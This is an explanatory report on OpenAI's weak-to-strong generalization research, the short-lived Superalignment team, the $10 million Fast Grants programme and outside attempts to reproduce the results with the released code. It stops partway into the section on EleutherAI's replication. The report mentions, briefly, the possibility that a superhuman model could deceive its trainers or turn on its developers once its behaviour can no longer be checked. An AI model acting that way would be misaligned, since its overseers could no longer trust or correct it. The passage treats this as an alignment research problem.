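# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the academic research on weak-to-strong generalization

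## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and why did OpenAI make it a research programme?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on answers from a less capable model, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team named the effect and measured it across a wide range of models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Superalignment is OpenAI's name for the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. No such systems existed in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the smarter machine. The team published the results together with open code and a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers, the Superalignment Fast Grants.

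### Training on human judgements

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Fortune (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. A user who asked the base version of GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

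Developers deal with this through further training, called fine-tuning. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The chat model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

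All of this assumes that the people at the start can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk for OpenAI's public forum, Burns and Izmailov (2024) illustrated this with a very short program. If a model writes code and says that it multiplies a number by two, many people can read the code, check the description, and reward or penalise the model accordingly. Burns and colleagues gave the contrasting example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater cannot reliably judge whether that code does what the user wanted, whether the model's answers about it are honest, or whether the code is safe to run. A rater who approves it anyway rewards work that looks good, whether or not it is. Burns and Izmailov saw this difficulty only beginning in early 2024, when people could still mostly follow what models did but OpenAI increasingly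 needed raters with expert knowledge, such as programmers.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and argued that a new team was needed because existing methods depend on human supervision and so would not scale to systems much smarter than their supervisors.

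The company also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the four years. This meant 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases did not count. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to this share, and one of them said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after founding it.

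OpenAI planned to build what it called a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would take over the team's work. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike explained that people would hand over research tasks one type at a time, such as running an experiment or suggesting the next one, until the system did 99 or 99.9 percent of the work. The system would first align a better version of itself, which would then take on harder parts of the problem.

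The plan's obvious point of failure is the first automated researcher. If it is untrustworthy, so is all its work, and it would produce far more than people could check. Leike told Filan that human feedback would not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. The team therefore needed a way to train models on tasks that people cannot judge. OpenAI named two approaches in the July announcement, scalable oversight and generalization. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people evaluate difficult work. Generalization tries to control how a model extends what it learned on tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. Weak-to-strong generalization grew out of the second approach. In the essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike credited the idea to Collin Burns and said that he probably would not have had it himself.

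### The founding experiment

In a preview talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) divided earlier alignment research into theory and experiments on current models. Theory could address future systems but gave no experimental feedback, while the experiments gave plenty of feedback but left out the problem of a supervisor less capable than the model it supervises. The team's new experiment made that problem measurable by scaling down both the supervisor and the model.

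Burns told the audience that he had conflicting intuitions about what would happen. The training procedure rewards the large model for reproducing the small model's answers, including the mistakes. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, it would reproduce them exactly and do no better than the small model. But the large model has probably already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. If so, the small model's labels only have to indicate which task the trainer wants done, and imperfect labels may be good enough for that.

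The procedure, for a given task, went as follows in the language experiments of Burns and colleagues:

1. They divided the training data in half. On the first half they fine-tuned a small pretrained model with ground-truth labels, meaning the correct answers from the dataset. This model is the weak teacher.
2. The weak teacher labelled the second half, which it had not seen. Its labels were probabilities, so a label might be 0.7 in favour of "correct", and many of them pointed the wrong way.
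3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on these labels. The student received no ground-truth labels.
4. They fine-tuned the same large model separately on ground-truth labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

The team then scored all three models on the same test set, using correct answers. The models came from a series of base models in the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Phrases like "GPT-2-level" in the results refer to capability, since GPT-2 itself was not in the series. To reduce the risk of tuning its methods to the test, the team set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets during development.

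The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 80% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has gained 20 of a possible 30 percentage points, so its PGR is 20/30, or about 0.67. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. It is occasionally above 1, which Burns and Izmailov attribute to random noise.

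PGR divides by the gap, so it doesn't measure how large the gap was. A student that gains two points has a PGR of 0.5 if the ceiling is four points above the teacher, but less than 0.07 if it is thirty points above. When the gap is narrow, small errors in measuring accuracy cause large errors in PGR.

### Results in three settings

Burns and colleagues first ran the experiment with plain fine-tuning, in which the student learns to match the teacher's labels. They reported PGR as a percentage. The scores are from 2023 and apply to the models OpenAI had then.

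| Setting | Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Yes-or-no questions from 22 public datasets | Above 20% even for very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Give the best move in a position | Near 0 for the smallest teachers; can exceed 40% when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
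| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chat answers a person preferred | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

The main finding was that the student beat its teacher in nearly every pairing, even though plain fine-tuning doesn't explicitly train it to do so. The result held across many sizes of teacher and student, and was strongest on the language datasets, which covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team had balanced the classes, so guessing would score 50%. Burns and Izmailov gave an example in which a GPT-2-level teacher reached about 62%, against a ceiling of about 90% for GPT-4. That left most of the gap between guessing and GPT-4's ceiling for the student to recover.

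It is unclear exactly how much of the gap plain fine-tuning recovered, because Burns and colleagues gave two different figures. In their introduction, they wrote that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovers about half of the gap on language tasks. Later, they gave a median of about 25% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. The lower figure is the relevant comparison for the improvements described below, because they used it as the baseline.

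The trend was the opposite in chess. With a fixed teacher, larger students had lower PGR, which is a discouraging sign for extrapolating to very large gaps between teacher and student. The models had also seen chess games in pretraining, and in some cases training on a much weaker teacher's labels made a student worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

Weak-to-strong generalization was weakest in reward modelling, the setting closest to how companies train chat models, since the data came from the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's own reward models. A PGR of 10% means that a strong reward model trained on a weak teacher's preferences ends up only slightly better than the teacher. Burns said reward modelling was arguably the setting the team cared about more, and two months after publication Burns and Izmailov said they still did not really understand why it went worse than the others.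 The team measured only how accurately these reward models predicted preferences. It did not train a chat model against them, so the experiment left open whether they would remain accurate when another model was trained to maximise their scores.

Burns and colleagues concluded from the shortfall that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. The conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), weakened this to "may scale poorly". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, given how much a small language model differs from a human rater.

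### The auxiliary confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning tells the student to agree with the teacher everywhere. The team's best-known remedy, the auxiliary confidence loss, gives the student some credit for keeping to its own prediction where the two disagree. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and Burns and colleagues used this one:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

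- x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and f_w(x) is the weak teacher's probability.
- CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target.
- CE(f(x), f_w(x)) is the ordinary term. It pulls the student towards the teacher's label.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to a definite answer: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. CE(f(x), f̂_t(x)) therefore pulls the student further in the direction it already leans.
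- t is set anew for each batch of training examples so that exactly half of them round to 1.
- α is the weight on the student's own answer. It begins at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students, or 0.5 for the rest.

The same loss can be written as a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", to which the teacher gives 0.3 and the student 0.8, and that 0.8 is above the threshold, so f̂_t(x) is 1. Under plain fine-tuning the target is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards the wrong answer. With α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, and the student's prediction barely changes. The added term also protects a student's confident mistakes from correction. The method therefore assumes that the student's confident predictions are better than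 the teacher's, which is a good assumption only if the student is much stronger.

The team's results agree with that. With the loss, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student, but small students did slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, said that GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level teacher performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Burns reported large improvements on about three quarters of the datasets, and Burns and Izmailov said the loss made results worse on two or three of the 22. The loss did not improve reward modelling.

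The rule for choosing t also limits where the method can be used. It assumes that half the answers are "yes", which was true here because the team had balanced its datasets. Burns and colleagues noted that the rule is practical only for classification with few classes. Most of what chat models do is free-form writing, which has no fixed list of answers to balance.

The team also checked that the confidence loss worked as intended, by making students copy fewer of their teachers' errors. Under plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their teachers on more questions than the teachers got right, so they must have been copying some errors. The confidence loss lowered this agreement, mostly on questions where the teacher was wrong. Copying also grew during training. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data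 once. Stopping when accuracy peaked gave a PGR on language tasks about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. The team called this cheating because finding the peak required the correct answers, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

Burns and Izmailov were surprised that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, because a larger model should fit any set of labels more easily. They said they had some intuitions about this but no full explanation.

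### Other methods the team tried

Bootstrapping crosses a large gap between teacher and student in several small steps. The weak teacher trains a slightly stronger model, that model labels fresh data for a stronger one, and so on up to the final student. The idea was already old in alignment theory, and the experiment let the team test it. On chess puzzles, plain fine-tuning had worked across small gaps but failed across large ones. When Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between teacher and student, accuracy kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and did not help with reward modelling. This makes sense, because PGR had not fallen in those settings as the gap widened, so smaller steps could add little.

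For reward modelling, the team also found that it helped to give the student extra unsupervised training before it saw any preference labels. This training used the ChatGPT conversations themselves, including both good and bad answers, with the human ratings removed. The team reasoned that a base model has had little need to represent the difference between better and worse chat answers, and that training on such text might make the difference more salient. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a strong ceiling that had received the same extra training. Combined with the cheating form of early stopping, the method reached a PGR of 30 to 40%. Burns and colleagues noted a possible flaw here too, because some of the answers came from people or stronger models, and the text may therefore have carried information that a weak supervisor would not have.

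The team also tried stronger weight decay, dropout, updating only a small part of the student's parameters, rephrasing the questions, and losses designed for noisy labels. None brought a clear improvement, though the team had not tuned each of them carefully. Noise-robust losses were a natural candidate because machine learning has a long tradition of training on unreliable labels. However, much of that work assumes that errors are random, while a weak teacher's errors follow a pattern that the student can learn.

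The team also tested whether fine-tuning was needed. On many tasks, prompting the largest models with a few correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. When the examples had weak labels instead, the largest students matched or beat plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally still did better. Some of the strong results on language tasks therefore reflect how easy it was to bring out abilities GPT-4 already had, whatever the method.

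### Two disanalogies

Burns and colleagues listed two ways their experiment differs from the situation it is meant to represent, both of which could make the results look too good.

The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say and think, including their errors, because they learn from human writing. If trained on human labels, such a model might simply learn to output what a human rater would say. The strong students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of small language models, and the larger students were particularly bad at it.

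The team tested how much this matters with an extreme case. It added a sentence to every question that stated the weak teacher's answer and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could imitate the teacher perfectly by copying a word from the prompt. Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the unaltered tasks. The setup is artificial, since a real model's input won't contain its human supervisors' errors, but the test shows that the effect depends on the teacher's mistakes being hard for the student to reproduce. Human supervision of a superhuman model may not meet that condition.

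In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained simple student classifiers on sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors. Students rose well above the accuracy of their labels when the errors were random flips, but hardly improved on it when the errors came from a model that the student could simulate exactly. A teacher's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well its student will do.

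The other disanalogy is leakage from pretraining. GPT-4's training text came from people, who are competent at the tasks in the 22 datasets, and probably included material similar to the test questions. The paper gives the example of SciQ, a set of simple science questions. The student may therefore have been trained on good answers before the weak teacher supervised it. A superhuman model would have no superhuman answers in its training text, so it would have to learn anything beyond human knowledge less directly, and that knowledge may be harder to draw out.

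The team addressed this worry with an experiment on images. The weak teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were classifiers built on DINO, a family of vision models trained on images without labels, so they could not have seen the answers. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%, and a larger one reached 64.2% against 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. The effect therefore does not require the student to have seen the task done before. The experiment cannot show whether recognising objects in photographs resembles the knowledge a superhuman model would have, and how reassuring the result is depends on that.

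### Its place in OpenAI's plans

Burns and colleagues proposed weak-to-strong training as one of several techniques for aligning the first AI system able to automate alignment research. That system would probably already exceed people in some respects, so people could not supervise it fully. The team suggested drawing out narrow judgements, such as whether a statement is true, whether code contains a security hole or whether an action endangers people, and then using the resulting model as a reward model or a safety check for other models.

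They also listed the assumptions behind this. Base models would have to lack long-term goals of their own, so that they would not deceive their trainers from the outset. Concepts such as honesty would have to be natural enough to the model for training to find them. The first useful automated researchers would have to be only moderately superhuman. Leike roughly quantified this last assumption in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He was targeting models up to about four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute beyond human level, a figure he called an educated guess, while superintelligence might be more than ten orders of magnitude beyond it.

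Leike was more reserved than the paper about relying on the method alone. In the experiment, researchers could use the correct answers to check whether the student generalized well. On a task that nobody can evaluate, they would have no such check and would be taking what the essay calls a "leap of faith". A superhuman model might well recognise when this was happening, which would make it a natural time to turn on its developers. Leike preferred to combine the method with scalable oversight. For example, people with AI assistance could produce better labels, and a strong model could then generalize from those. Alternatively, developers could train a model with one approach and check it with the other.

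A listener at the preview talk had raised the same difficulty, asking how anyone would know whether a model had generalized as its human labellers intended. Burns answered that this needed much more science. One possibility, he said, was to test whether the labels were consistent with several different generalizations, in which case nobody should trust the one that training happened to produce.

The experiment was easier to run than most alignment research. Burns and colleagues emphasised that it works with any pair of models and any task with known answers, and that it requires neither human raters nor the most expensive systems. A university group could run it on small public models and get a result quickly. Burns said that alignment now felt more like a normal machine learning problem than probably ever before, but that it lacked people. OpenAI offered the code and the grants to help address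 that shortage.

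## What did the Superalignment Fast Grants offer, and on what terms?

The Superalignment Fast Grants were a $10 million programme for outside research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems. OpenAI launched it on 14 December 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Burns and colleagues presented the grants and the open code as a way to "kickstart more research in this area". But the programme covered much more than their paper, and in its final form it reserved no money for weak-to-strong generalization.

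### Sums and dates

In its launch announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI invited academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers to apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, with half for a stipend and half for computing time and research costs. OpenAI did not announce how it would divide the $10 million between grants and fellowships.

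The programme was fast by the standards of research funding. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, a little over nine weeks after the launch, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of that date. The application was short. OpenAI advised applicants to describe their background, what they concretely planned to work on, and why it mattered for the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Applicants could attach longer material, but OpenAI expected many applications and said that crisp ones would stand out.

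A student who needed more computing time than the fellowship covered could apply for an ordinary grant. A researcher could appear in several applications for different projects, as long as each application mentioned the others.

Universities passed the call on to their own researchers. Northwestern University's *OpenAI* notice listed the grant amounts, the deadline and a contact person, and the University of Nairobi's *Superalignment Fast Grants* page reproduced the list of research directions. The call therefore reached well beyond the few people already working on alignment, and beyond the United States, though neither notice shows who applied.

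### What research qualified

OpenAI named three directions that it particularly wanted to fund:

- Weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI asked whether researchers could understand and control how strong models generalize from weak supervision.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. OpenAI suggested that this might lead to a lie detector for AI.
- Scalable oversight of other AI systems' work on complex tasks.

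It then added a longer, non-exhaustive list. This included honesty, "chain-of-thought faithfulness" (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that led to its answer), adversarial robustness (how well a model performs when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail), and building evaluations and testbeds.

This breadth fitted Leike's plan to combine weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight. But it also meant that a group could spend an entire Superalignment grant without training a strong model on a weak model's labels, so a paper that names the programme is not necessarily about weak-to-strong generalization.

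For researchers who did choose that subject, Burns had outlined three kinds of work in the preview talk on 9 December. They could build experiments that more closely resembled the future problem, and keep revising them as they learned more about future models. They could look for better training methods, above all for reward modelling, where the team's own methods had done worst. Burns expected many ideas from neighbouring fields such as robustness to carry over. They could also study when and why the methods work. He thought this was necessary because aligning a superhuman model would require very high trust in the method, which good test scores alone would not provide.

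### Conditions

OpenAI asked little of grantees. They had to send a brief progress email every quarter and, at the end of the grant, publish their results or otherwise make them public. A preprint or a web page would apparently have been enough.

In return, OpenAI planned to invite grantees to a shared workspace on Slack, a messaging service, where it hoped they would trade ideas and intermediate results with its researchers and other people working on alignment. It also planned office hours and other chances to discuss research with its staff. This could have been very helpful to someone new to alignment, since few universities then had anyone who could answer questions about it.

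Such help depended on the people behind the programme staying in their roles. OpenAI credited 18 contributors in the announcement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, was listed first, and the others included the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, as well as Burns and Izmailov from the weak-to-strong paper. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about two months after the date by which it had promised to answer applicants. A fellowship that began that spring would have had most of its year left.

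OpenAI hoped to pay the fellowship's $75,000 for computing and research directly to the student in most cases, so that the student would decide how to use it. Universities normally receive and administer research money on a student's behalf. OpenAI also hoped to continue the fellowships after the first year if they went well.

It is unclear how often OpenAI paid students directly. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the annual filing of the nonprofit that governs the company, reports no more than $5,000 in total grants to individuals in the United States. Two of the awards that it labels "Superalignment Research Grant" are for exactly $150,000, the value of a fellowship, and both went to universities. They may have been fellowships that OpenAI paid through the university, or ordinary grants of the same size. OpenAI could also have paid students through one of its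 companies, whose payments would not appear in this filing.

### The cancelled prizes

Five days before the launch, Burns said in his preview talk that the team would give over $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper during the following year, and a further $7 million in grants. He said more details of the prizes would come later that week. The announcement instead offered $10 million in grants and no prizes.

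According to a note now attached to the transcript of the talk, the prize money went into the Fast Grants. The note doesn't explain the change. The sums also don't match exactly, because $7 million and "over $2 million" add up to $10 million only if the prizes were going to be worth nearly $3 million. Otherwise, somebody must have added money that week.

The change probably helped newcomers. A prize is paid after the work is finished, so it mainly suits people who already have a salary and access to computers. A grant is paid beforehand, which is more useful to a student or a lab moving in from another subject. But the funder has to choose between proposals before seeing any results, which would have been harder than usual here because OpenAI was seeking applicants with no record in the field.

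The change also removed the only money reserved for weak-to-strong generalization. Burns had described the prizes as being for work on the paper, while the $7 million in grants covered weak-to-strong generalization and other areas of superalignment. After the prize money moved, proposals on weak-to-strong generalization had to compete for all funding with proposals on interpretability, oversight and the other areas on OpenAI's list.

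### How much Eric Schmidt paid

OpenAI did not state Schmidt's share of the $10 million in its announcement. Aschenbrenner also gave no figure in his own post about the launch, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, where he wrote that he was "very grateful to Eric Schmidt for the support".

The only specific claim about the funding comes from a comment under a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter wrote, without citing a source, that at least half of the funding came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the programme.

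Tax records give it some support. In its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI's nonprofit reported $5,023,159 in contributions, up from $1,611 the year before. The schedule of contributors has a single entry, with "RESTRICTED" in place of the donor's name and the amount. The nonprofit has to list every large donor there, so one donor probably gave most or all of the money. OpenAI's own companies were probably not the source, since the line for contributions from related organisations is blank. A gift of about $5 million from Schmidt would be half of the programme's funding.

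The 2024 figures fit the same explanation. The nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions that year, but it gave out a total of $4,927,000 in awards it labelled as Superalignment grants, nearly as much as it had received in 2023.

However, nonprofits normally record unspent donations for a particular programme as assets with donor restrictions. OpenAI reported no such assets at the end of 2023, even though it had announced the grants only two weeks earlier and was still taking applications. Schmidt may have attached no binding conditions to his gift, or the donor may have been someone else. The records are consistent with Schmidt having paid about half, but do not prove it, and contain no sign that he paid more.

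The programme was large by the standards of OpenAI's nonprofit, whether or not the nonprofit paid for it. All the grants the nonprofit made in 2023 came to about $2.6 million, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI was offering for alignment research alone.

### The case made to academics

Burns closed the preview talk by giving machine learning researchers five reasons to work on weak-to-strong generalization. Most of the programme's terms correspond to one of these reasons.

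He began by saying that the experiments needed little computing power and were quick to set up and repeat. For a student, the fellowship's $75,000 for computing and research would go further than in most work on large models. But in its announcement, OpenAI did not offer access to the GPT-4-family base models that the team had used. Researchers who wanted to repeat the experiment would have to use other models and find out whether the results carried over.

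Burns also argued that the work was closer to ordinary machine learning than any other direction in alignment he knew of. He said people could contribute right away without a deep background in alignment, and that expertise from other areas could be extremely useful. OpenAI built the eligibility rules on the same idea. It required no experience in alignment and said it was actively looking for researchers new to the subject. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* page for applicants described controlling AI systems much smarter than people as "a solvable machine learning problem".

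This was a reasonable description of the experiment, but less clearly of the problem the experiment represents, where nobody has correct answers to score against. Researchers from ordinary machine learning were well prepared to raise PGR on tasks with known answers, but their training gave them no special advantage in determining whether those gains would apply to superhuman models.

His third reason was that the question is interesting in itself. A machine learning researcher would naturally ask whether a student can outperform its teacher, when this happens and how to make it happen as well as possible. Burns cared about the consequences for alignment, but told his listeners they could care about the problem without sharing that concern.

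He also thought the problem was tractable. "I think you can do much better than us," he told them, because the team had only begun to explore it and many easy improvements remained. OpenAI's announcement also described "lots of low-hanging fruit". The results so far only partly supported this. The confidence loss had worked well on language tasks, but most of what the team tried had done little for reward modelling. There was room to improve, but in December 2023 nobody had tried for long enough to know how easy that would be.

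The last reason, and the one Burns gave for his own work on the problem, was importance. He expected that people would need to align superhuman models, thought this could easily happen sooner than expected, and considered weak-to-strong generalization one of the most promising ways to do it. OpenAI repeated in the announcement that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. A short form and a four-week decision make sense for a funder that believes this, since a slower process would take up a noticeable part of that time.

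## What could an outside group do with the released code, and did the results hold up?

An outside group could use OpenAI's code to repeat the image experiment and, with public models in place of the GPT-4 family, the language classification experiment. It could not repeat the ChatGPT reward modelling experiment. The main finding held up when EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested it on open models in *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, but the benefit of the auxiliary confidence loss was much less clear at the model sizes EleutherAI used.

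### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the code with the paper, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell it. Five of the paper's authors wrote this code, but the published results came from different code. Burns and colleagues call the main part a "re-implementation" of the language experiment, and warn that it is "not well tested" and that its settings differ from the paper's. In their experience it gives qualitatively similar results if the two models differ greatly in size and the user runs it with several seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a run, such as how to divide the data.

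The code supports eight language models. Four are the public sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four are Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It also comes with five datasets:

- SciQ, science questions
- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage
- CosmosQA, reading comprehension
- Amazon Polarity, positive and negative product reviews
- Anthropic's HH dataset, human preferences between chat answers

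Only the first three datasets are among the paper's 22. A user can add another by writing a short function that turns each example into a text and a label.

A user can train the student with plain cross-entropy, the confidence loss or a product loss. The product loss sets the student's target by multiplying the teacher's probability for each answer by the student's own. In preliminary trials, Burns and colleagues found that the product loss beat plain cross-entropy on two language tasks but did worse than the confidence loss. They thought it might be easier to adapt to free-form writing because it treats each example separately. The repository has no scripts for chess, bootstrapping, prompting, or the extra unsupervised training that had helped with reward modelling.

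Several settings differ from the paper in ways that could change the results:

| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | When accuracy against held-out weak labels peaks | After two passes through the data |
| Maximum weight on the student's own answer | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the rest | 0.5 |
| How that weight rises | Steadily over the first 20% of training | To 0.05 over the first 10%, then straight to 0.5 |
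| Answers that the confidence loss rounds to "yes" | Half of each batch | The average share of "yes" in the batch's weak labels |

The sudden jump in the confidence loss's weight is probably a mistake, since this stage is labeled a warm-up in the code. The new rounding rule makes the confidence loss usable on unbalanced data, unlike the paper's rule. Early stopping on weak labels raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points in the paper's language experiments, so leaving it out should lower scores a little.

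In an early version of the instructions published with the code, Burns and colleagues wrote that they might update it significantly in the coming week. They later replaced the main script with a simpler one, but OpenAI no longer appears to maintain the repository. SourcePulse's *weak-to-strong*, a page that tracks the repository's activity, lists the last change as a year old and shows no bug reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. It also lists about 2,500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

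### The image example

The image experiment is a separate program. AlexNet labels the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A DINO model converts each image into a list of numbers, and the program trains one simple layer to predict AlexNet's labels from those numbers. It uses 40,000 images for training and the rest for testing. Training takes little computing because the DINO model never changes.

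The published example results are better than those in the paper. The smaller student reached 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and the larger one 66.6% against 74.0%. AlexNet again scored 56.6%, so PGR was about 67% and 57%, compared with 58% and 42% in the paper. Burns and colleagues note that randomness may change the figures, but do not explain the difference. The effect appears both times, but PGR differed by up to 16 points between two nearly identical experiments from the same team, so it is not a precise measurement.

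### One run from start to finish

The simplest command in the instructions uses the two smallest GPT-2 models and, by default, SciQ. The program does the following:

1. It loads up to 20,000 training questions and makes each one a yes-or-no task. For SciQ, it pairs the question with the correct answer about half the time and with a wrong answer otherwise. The model has to judge whether the answer is correct.
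2. It splits the examples in half at random, trains the smallest GPT-2 on the first half as the weak teacher, and saves that teacher's labels for the second half.
3. It trains two copies of the medium-sized GPT-2. One learns from the correct answers in the first half and sets the ceiling, and the other learns from the saved labels and is the student.
4. It tests all the models on the same separate set of questions. A plotting notebook then calculates PGR.

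The student and the ceiling therefore train on different questions. An older script, still in the repository, trains both on the second half, which is a slightly cleaner comparison. The notebook leaves out pairs where the ceiling performs no better than the teacher, since PGR is not meaningful for them.

*Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginner's guide on the forum LessWrong, gives the results of this command. The teacher scored 65.0%, the student 65.5% and the ceiling 69.9%, for a PGR of about 0.1. SciQ's test set has 1,000 questions, so the student got five more right than its teacher, which could easily be chance. The run confirms that the code works, but the two models are too close in ability to test whether the effect is real.

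### Hardware and time

The guide's author used one rented graphics card with 48 GB of memory and recommended at least 60 GB of disk space. The code failed with newer versions of its software libraries until the author added one setting to one line. Memory is the main constraint. Burns and colleagues wrote in the code's comments that the largest GPT-2 should run on a single V100, a data-centre card from 2017, but that they expected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to need many cards. The 72-billion-parameter version takes about 60 GB on each of eight cards, even with a memory-saving method.

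OpenAI did not publish running times. With the default settings, each model trains on 10,000 examples twice. At a cautious guess of ten examples per second for a small GPT-2 on one modern GPU, that would take about half an hour. The simplest command trains five models, because it also trains each model on labels from another copy of itself, so it should finish in an afternoon.

The notebook's full comparison takes much more computing power. It covers seven models, up to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and requires 35 training runs for one dataset and one seed. A group with less computing power can freeze the language model and train only its final layer. Burns and colleagues found that this was much faster and gave lower accuracy but similar trends. Their first evidence that the confidence loss and bootstrapping worked came from such experiments.

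### What outsiders could not repeat

OpenAI did not release the GPT-4-family base models, which shared a general architecture and pretraining dataset and so differed mainly in scale. GPT-2 and Qwen also differ in architecture and training data, so an outside group that uses GPT-2 to supervise Qwen cannot attribute the result to the difference in capability alone.

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some GPT models on its own servers, but they cannot change the loss. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes this problem with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. Without access to the model's weights, the researchers could not use the confidence loss as a comparison for their method, so they approximated it by training the model on two answers to each question, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. The approximation is rough because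 the strong model's answers stay fixed, while the confidence loss's blended target changes as the student learns.

The ChatGPT preference data is also private. The repository includes the HH dataset as a public alternative, but the released code shows the model one conversation and has it predict whether that conversation was the preferred one, while the paper's reward models compared two answers to the same request. Judging a single conversation is harder, because a rejected answer may be good and only slightly worse than the other. A poor score on HH therefore would not confirm the paper's poor result on reward modelling.

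The chess puzzles came from a public website, but an outside group would have had to write its own code to repeat that experiment. It would also have needed a model pretrained on enough chess games. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player.

Outsiders could not compare their results with OpenAI's on individual datasets, even for the 22 public language datasets. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their charts with numbers in random order, citing confidentiality. For example, a group that found no effect on BoolQ would not know whether OpenAI had found one.

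### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI wrote its own code, based in part on OpenAI's. The weak teacher, Qwen1.5 0.5B, had half a billion parameters, and the strong student, Meta's Llama 3 8B, had eight billion. The group used 25 datasets: the paper's 22, a second version of SciQ that included supporting evidence, and two others.

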